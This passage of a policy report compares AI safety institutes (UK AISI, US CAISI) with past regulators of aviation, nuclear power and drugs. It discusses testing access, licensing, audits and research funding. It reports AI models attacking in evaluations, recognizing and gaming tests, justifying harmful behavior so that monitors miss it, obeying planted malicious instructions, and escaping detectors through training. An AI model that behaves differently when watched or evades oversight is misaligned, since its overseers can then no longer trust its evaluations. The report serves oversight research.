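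The terms changed on October 15, when Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, along with company computers and office space. Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

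Better access did not give the public better evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Readers therefore cannot check METR's conclusion. The NRC's advisers had the same problem in 2001 with the confidential risk calculations that utilities submitted, though there a public agency had at least seen the originals.

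### Tests, fixes and standards

Some of AISI's work resembles the FAA's fire research, which tested proposed fixes before anybody relied on them. One proposed safeguard against biological weapons is to remove dangerous data before training a model. In October 2026, AISI reported on this method for *open-weight* protein models, which anybody can download and modify. The filtering worked and did little damage to the models' other abilities, but it might stop working after *fine-tuning*, in which somebody trains a downloaded model further on new data. The FAA learned that a fix can pass in ordinary conditions and fail in rougher ones when it crashed a Boeing 720 full of treated fuel.

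For alignment, the institute mostly pays outside researchers to look for remedies. Its Alignment Project chose its first 60 research projects in February 2026, when new partners brought its total funding to £27 million, according to AISI. That would average £450,000 per project if all of it went to those 60. This arrangement is closer to the NRC's research contracts than to the FAA's laboratory. It is also cooperative research, because Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the backers. These companies have an interest in which remedies get studied, although a method that makes models safer would also benefit the public.

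CAISI has done more to measure and compare products. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could test without the company's permission because anyone can download them. Software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. The Commerce Department welcomed the result. By contrast, in 1953 the Commerce Secretary tried to dismiss the director of the Bureau of Standards after its staff found an American battery additive worthless. CAISI's finding may be as sound as the Bureau's, but because it suited the department, it is little evidence of whether CAISI could publish one that did not.

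CAISI's work on standards follows NIST's usual practice. In January 2026 it published a draft guide, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on how to choose, run and report benchmarks, the standard sets of questions and tasks that developers use to score models. The guide could help two laboratories get the same score from the same model. As with the cigarette test, agreement between laboratories would not prove that the score predicts harm.

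### American licensing in practice

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. According to Jones, the department was concerned that users could get around the models' safeguards. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that these measures amount to licensing in practice.

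The Trump administration's AI testing framework differs from licensing at the NRC or the FDA, where an applicant knows the rules it must meet and can challenge a refusal. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). CAISI is the government's main civilian office for testing models, but because of this secrecy outsiders cannot tell how much its results count when officials decide whether a company may release a model.

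CAISI's position has changed because its parent department has forced a company to withdraw its products. Allen Astin could tell senators that his Bureau only found facts and left regulation to others. CAISI's staff can still say the same about themselves, but a company that lets them test a model has to consider what the rest of the department might do with the result. That could make companies take the tests more seriously, but could also make them less willing to volunteer information.

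Another American arrangement leaves the checking to the companies. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On December 3 they agreed to some dates, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by then. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding, and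 Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that it carries no penalties for missing a date.

The accord's auditing arrangement resembles the FAA's delegation of certification to Boeing, but with less government control. The FAA wrote the rules that Boeing's certification unit applied, supervised the unit and could revoke its powers. Under the accord, as Reuters describes it, companies choose their own auditors, and CAISI neither approves them nor sets the standards they will use. An outside auditor should be more independent than an engineer on Boeing's payroll. But delegation works best for questions with a settled answer, and the AI auditors are due to start a month before the companies have agreed to have minimum standards in place.

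### No accepted theory of failure

The older agencies usually knew what kind of failure they were looking for. They came closest to the present situation with AI in 1970, when emergency cooling water flowed out of a model reactor in Idaho, which nobody had predicted. Even then, engineers knew which accident they feared and understood the basic physics behind it.

Nobody has equivalent knowledge of advanced AI models. Anthropic has all the records of how it trained Mythos 5 but could not identify a single root cause of the model's biased reasoning. AISI's researchers suspect that training too strongly rewarded finishing tasks, but they had too little information to be confident. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests for this kind of failure as "still nascent". Jones quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, as saying that "we do not yet have a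 plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Without a theory, a model's good behavior in 100 scenarios is weak evidence about a different kind of scenario. A regulator also can't specify a margin like the NRC's 2,200°F limit, because nobody knows what quantity to measure. This difference is serious but may not be permanent. Regulators did not trust a realistic calculation of a cooling accident until 1988, after nearly two decades of experiments.

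### Products that last a few months

Those two decades are harder to find when the product keeps changing. Argonne needed seven years to publish its main results on new cladding alloys, and the FDA's research projects usually take three to four years. Cladding and medicines stay in use long enough for such results to matter. AISI published its study 87 days after it detected the incident, which is very fast by those standards, but Anthropic had released a successor to Mythos 5 after about five weeks. The 87 days is also almost three times the longest early-access period in the June executive order.

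NIST's face recognition program is the best precedent, because it runs the same test on different products. AISI can reuse its 100 scenarios in much the same way, and has already used them to compare models from several generations. Reusing a test works for a known danger but helps less with a new one, which researchers first have to notice and understand, as the Argonne team did when some alloys began to absorb hydrogen.

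### Expertise and computers inside the companies

Regulators have often had to borrow experts. The FDA needed outside chemists during the heparin crisis, and American car regulators turned to NASA's engineers. There is no large public agency like NASA to ask about AI, because the people and computers that produce the most advanced models are mostly inside a few companies. AISI has shown that a government can recruit good researchers, but they still depend on developers for the models.

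The difference in equipment is larger still. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a critic of the company lists $500 billion of deals for computing power among its actions, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes them as ordinary business. That is more than 5,000 times AISI's annual budget in 2025. The comparison is crude, because the deals probably cover many years and serve customers as well as research. But AISI could not train its own version of a leading model to find out which part of the training causes a fault.

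The AEC could learn from LOFT, a small test reactor, because the reactor obeyed the same physics as a large one. A public institute can experiment on small models, and some of what it learns will apply to larger ones, but it can't be sure that a small model will show the failure it wants to study. In AISI's exercises, more capable models tended to attack more often within some product lines. The attack rate rose from 0% to 7% to 32% across three OpenAI models.

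### Products that recognize a test

A seat cushion burns in the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but an AI model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. Suppose that it misbehaves in a share *m* of real situations, recognizes a share *a* of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognizes. Testers will then see misbehavior at a rate of

*m*(1 − *a*).

If a model misbehaves in 20% of the tests it doesn't recognize and in none of those it does, and it recognizes 10% of tests, evaluators will see a misbehavior rate of 18%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognizes 95% of tests, they will see a rate of 1%, and the successor will appear much safer. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's exercises, and the later Anthropic models did so much more often.

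Tests can also overstate the danger. In its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra described the results it was getting as fabricated in 89% of runs, and a model that thinks nothing is real may attack more freely than it would in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behavior as important evidence, because some models also describe their surroundings as simulated during real use.

The closest precedent for AI models that recognize tests is from car regulation. In 2015 the EPA announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize laboratory emissions tests and to pollute much more on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the difference by measuring emissions while driving. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, so the government could punish the company and make it fix the cars. Nobody appears to have designed AI models to recognize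 tests, and a developer that wanted to remove the ability might not know how.

The AI equivalent of a road test is watching models in ordinary use, but the companies hold those records. Their monitoring may also miss the problem. According to Anthropic's analysis of a similar incident of its own, cited by Järviniemi and colleagues, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behavior because the model's reasoning justified it. The alternative is more realistic tests, which can be dangerous. The July test was realistic partly because it was connected to the internet, which is how the model reached a real person. AISI no longer provides internet access by default. The FAA, by contrast, could crash a full-sized airliner without endangering anyone because it had an empty lake bed.

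## Testing only, or research too: what the precedents say for AI

AISI no longer gives models internet access by default, so it needs another way to make its tests realistic, and finding one will take research. People disagree about how much of that research a government institute should do, and whether it should also look for ways to make models safer.

### Three views of the job

The narrowest view is that an institute should test models and leave everything else to others. In Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that the federal government needs a strong ability to evaluate whether advanced models could help determined attackers cause catastrophes. He wanted the American institute, now CAISI, to have more money for this work and a nonregulatory role. Few people argue outright that an institute should do no research, but a government short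 of money could easily keep the testing and drop the rest.

NIST's face recognition program supports this view, because its rankings gave companies a reason to improve their software without NIST writing better software itself. But NIST always knew the right answer, since two photographs either show the same person or they don't. The heparin case is a better guide to problems nobody knows to look for, because chemists had to go beyond the official test to find the contaminant. AI tests have a related weakness, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, points out: they can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one.

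Other people want institutes to do research that improves testing. An early member of the American institute's staff said on a Lawfare podcast that its mandate was to advance the science of AI safety through guidelines, research and testing before release. France's AI evaluation center is responsible for developing new tests, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) urge AISI to deepen its research on subjects such as identifying AI agents and tracing their actions. They don't want it to overstretch its staff by becoming a research funder, although it already funds alignment research.

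The FAA's work on aircraft seats is a good precedent for research that supports testing. The researchers first burned full-scale cabins, so they knew what a cheap laboratory test had to predict. The NRC's later cladding research is the main warning, because its findings did not lead to a stricter rule.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* describes a larger plan, in which the Commerce Department would pay an outside organization to run a laboratory, as the Energy Department does at Oak Ridge. The laboratory would evaluate models and also do fundamental research, including on *interpretability* (working out what happens inside a model). A small version with dozens of staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year.

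The laboratory could pay more than CAISI, which must follow federal hiring rules. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. But recent laboratories of this kind have taken about 18 months to set up. The federation acknowledges that critics have accused existing laboratories of drifting from their missions and have accused the Energy Department of micromanaging its laboratories.

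The AI Security Institute (AISI) takes the broadest view of its job. According to *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, it will conduct and fund research on reducing risks as well as measuring them, because capabilities are growing faster than safeguards. *Our Research Agenda* lists, among its criteria for choosing work, whether a government-backed research body is best placed to deliver the solution.

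Geoffrey Irving, AISI's departing chief scientist, used to think most safety research belonged inside companies, which have the most advanced models and computing power. He calls that "a bad take" in *Reflections on AISI* (2026). He still thinks some work goes most smoothly inside a company, but believes company researchers explore too few strategies.

The fuel tank research shows that a public body can find a fix that advisers had judged impractical. But the FAA's researchers knew what oxygen level they had to reach, and AISI's alignment researchers have no such numerical target. *UK AISI's Alignment Team* says that no known technical method is reliable past artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

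They planned to sketch *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe, and turn the gaps in those arguments into research problems. FDA drug reviewers start in much the same way when they propose studies to fill gaps that keep them from judging a drug. Alignment research can therefore begin with a question that an evaluator needs to answer, so the second and third views are less distinct than they look.

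### The 1986 principles

The committee that criticized the NRC's research in 1986 also asked who should pay for nuclear safety research, who should set its agenda and who should do it. In the National Research Council's *Revitalizing Nuclear Safety Research* (1986), it gave five principles for the first two questions:

1. Industry should normally pay for research that mainly benefits industry, though other considerations can outweigh this.
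2. Government should contribute when society can expect to gain more from the research than industry can.
3. Industry should pay for much of the research that regulation requires. The regulator should pay when it needs to protect its independence, get results in time or explore issues involving great uncertainty.
4. Anyone who pays for research should help to set its agenda.
5. The people who do the research, and independent experts, should also help to set the agenda.

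The committee thought that industry would otherwise invest too little because research may not pay off, competitors soon learn the results, and a project may cost more than one company can afford. It wanted the work done by competent researchers with suitable facilities, and it wanted the regulator's independence protected whenever the results would directly affect regulation.

The committee also thought the NRC could order companies to do more of the research themselves. The agency would need access to their facilities and raw data, peer review of the results, and enough expertise to evaluate the companies' claims. The committee used "who pays" to mean who controls the money, so the principles would allow a regulator to spend industry fees on research it directs.

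The committee based these principles on its best judgment and did not test them. They are still useful for AI because they separate three questions that people tend to merge when they argue about "testing or research".

| AI task | Who should pay | Who should set the agenda | Who should do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rechecking a company's tests for dangerous capabilities | Government, or the company under strict safeguards | Government | People independent of the company |
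| Developing a way to detect deception | Government | Government, with advice from companies and outside experts | Several groups, some of them working inside companies |
| Training safer models | Companies, with a government contribution | Government and companies together | Companies, universities and nonprofits |

#### Rechecking a company's tests

For a second check on a company's model, the third principle overrides the first. The first suggests that the company should pay, since it benefits if customers trust the result, as they may. But the check has little value unless it is independent, and a government that wants the answer before a release cannot wait for the company to volunteer it.

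The committee's cheaper alternative was to make the company do the work and let the regulator inspect the raw data. The EU's AI Office has enough legal power to come close to this, but AISI and CAISI do not.

The principles also do not help an institute when another government blocks its access to models. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked AI companies in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days. The 1986 committee encouraged countries to share research costs, but it was writing about reactors, each of which stayed in one country under one regulator.

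#### Detecting deception

Companies and governments would both benefit from a reliable way to tell when a model is deceiving its users. The committee usually recommended cooperative research when the benefits were shared like this. It made an exception for problems too poorly understood for industry to decide what to do or for the regulator to specify the research it wanted. In those cases, it said, the regulator should pay for the research and set the agenda.

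Detecting deception falls under the exception. AISI has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Irving also says that AISI's work depends on the state of the field. Developers broadly agree about how somebody might misuse a model to make a biological weapon, and they have defenses, so AISI can try to break them. When AISI began to study how to control models that resist control, no developer had any defenses, so its researchers had to invent some and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun to use monitors as defenses of this kind.

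The principles don't settle whether to publish a method that works. Suppose that a detector catches 80 of a model's 100 deceptive answers, and that the developer trains the model until the detector finds nothing. If training removes only the answers that the detector can catch, the other 20 remain undetected. Regulators don't have this problem with cladding, because it doesn't adapt to their tests. An institute could keep some detectors secret, as NIST does with its photographs, but then outside scientists could not check whether they work.

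#### Training safer models

Alignment research would improve the models that companies sell. When the UK government launched AISI's Alignment Project, it argued that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to people adopting AI. Under the first principle, companies should therefore pay for most of the research. But a company that discovers a better method cannot keep all the benefit, because rivals may copy the method and people who never use AI may be safer, so the second principle supports a government contribution. The committee's point about cost applies much less here, since the leading AI companies can afford far more than AISI can.

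The committee expected the Energy Department to fund most research of this kind, though it thought the NRC would sometimes have good reason to join in. A government could likewise fund alignment research through a body other than the one that tests the models. The case for public money is therefore stronger than the case for putting the research inside the institute.

The principles don't determine how much to spend, because applying them requires comparing the expected benefit to society with the expected return to industry, and nobody can estimate either for an alignment method that may not work. They also depend on research keeping up with the industry. In 1986 American utilities had ordered no new reactors for almost a decade, so a late result still applied to most of the plants in operation.

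### Rules for an institute that does research

An institute should reserve part of its budget for problems that its own scientists choose, as the 1986 committee recommended for every government agency that does research. Good intentions are not enough, because anticipatory projects can always rank last, as they did at the NRC in 2001. If an institute with 100 technical staff reserved 20%, as Thomas Murley suggested for the NRC, it would have about 20 fewer people for urgent tests, and some of those 20 might study what interests them instead of what officials need. The share would be safer if it were set by law, because ministers can change an institute's priorities quickly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts two changes to AISI's mandate in 15 months. But a law gives only limited protection, since the EPA had a share for long-term research set by law and still closed its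 research office.

Officials with power over a release should have to respond to the institute's findings. Nobody at the FAA had reason to order an experiment on the 737 MAX software, and the NRC's commissioners could leave the cladding rule undecided for years. The campaign group ControlAI wants Britain to turn AISI into an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards. A more modest rule would require officials who can delay a release to answer each serious finding in writing by a fixed date. Either change would make the institute's findings matter more and give companies more reason to fight them, as Jess Ritchie fought the Bureau's battery tests. If access remained voluntary, some companies might stop submitting models.

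The institute also needs a legal right to raw data and samples. The government misjudged the polio vaccine in 1955 partly because it had not seen the records of discarded lots. For AI, the right should cover every test run, not just a summary, and a version of the model without safety filters. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, endorsed part of this idea in November 2026, when he told a parliamentary committee that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Byrne, a member of Parliament, responded that Anthropic had just redacted much of an evaluator's evidence.

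A right to data would require legislation, and the institute would have to protect secrets that thieves and foreign governments want. Experts who work inside a company for years may also come to see themselves as part of it, which is the influence Kwak worries about.

Researchers should be free to publish unwelcome results. The AEC tried to hide its 1970 cooling tests, whereas NIST published its 2019 findings on face recognition errors. The institute should decide which dangerous details to remove, because a company with that power could also use it to hide embarrassing ones. However, companies may cooperate less if results are published, and a developer may train its next model to pass a test that it has read about.

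Companies can help pay for research if they don't control the money. The FDA's generic drug program shows that a written agreement can protect research that industry funds, while the NRC's fees did not stop its research from shrinking. The AI Security Institute (AISI) already lists governments, charitable foundations, Amazon Web Services and AI companies among the backers of its Alignment Project. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that researchers get grants, computing power and advice from AISI's scientists.

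Companies that support government AI research gain several kinds of influence. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that AWS and Anthropic were supplying computing power. The project's advisory board included a member of OpenAI's board alongside the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, does not want industry to set the agenda and warns that a regulator may need to rent computers from companies whose products it oversees. Having companies commit to several years of payments into an independently managed fund would reduce the risk, but they might then offer less.

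Outside reviewers should regularly examine the whole program, including what it leaves out. Outside reviewers pointed out that the NRC had neglected human factors and that NIST lacked a specialist who could have questioned the NSA's random number generator. Reviews take staff time, and in AI many qualified reviewers work for AI companies or hope to. Scientists from other fields could judge whether an experiment was sound, but not always whether it was the right one to do.

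### Objections to doing research

One objection to combining research with testing is that researchers will neglect testing because they find their own projects more interesting. Cavanaugh and Camilleri raise a related concern about overstretching AISI's staff. At the older agencies, urgent work more often displaced research, as happened at both the FDA and the NRC. Research may help an institute hire testers. The Federation of American Scientists argues that many senior company researchers want more freedom to do fundamental work and publish it, and that some accept much lower salaries at universities to get it.

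The objection that an institute will start to promote its own fixes is harder to answer. The same worry helps to justify Congress's decision to limit the NRC to "confirmatory assessment". The British government has already tied alignment research to faster AI adoption and national competitiveness, so ministers may want AISI's projects to look successful.

The FAA abandoned its fuel additive after its own test failed, but that failure was easy to see because the aircraft caught fire on film. The failure of an alignment method might be harder to see, because the model could behave well in every test and badly somewhere else. AISI could reduce the risk of misjudging its own methods by having a separate team test each one and by publishing the criteria for success in advance. That would take more staff, and both teams would still answer to the same director.

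Public research might also duplicate what companies already do. In testing, some duplication is intended, as long as the second test does not repeat the company's mistakes. In alignment, Irving and his co-founders argue in *Resolution (fka Sequent)* that most safety research at AI companies "has collapsed into too few total bets", nearly all of them experimental. They want more theory, which might give reason to expect a model to behave well in untested situations.

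The argument depends on whether different approaches fail for different reasons. Suppose that every company pursues the same approach, which has a 50% chance of working. Another team on that approach would add little, because it would probably fail whenever the others did. A team with a quite different approach and only a 20% chance of success would raise the overall chance to

1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 60%.

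If the two approaches shared a hidden flaw, the gain would be smaller. The founders don't claim to know the real odds, and they admit that none of their approaches is very likely to succeed alone. They are also raising money, so they have a reason to stress the gaps in company research.

They have chosen to fill those gaps outside government. Resolution is a nonprofit that includes several members of AISI's alignment team, and it hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, more than AISI's entire 2025 budget. Its founders decided against joining an AI company partly because they may need to warn the public loudly if they find only obstacles. That may be harder for a government institute, since ministers control its budget.

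If Resolution succeeds, AISI could test Resolution's methods without having a rival fix to defend. But the separation would not be complete, because Irving plans to stay on as an adviser to AISI.
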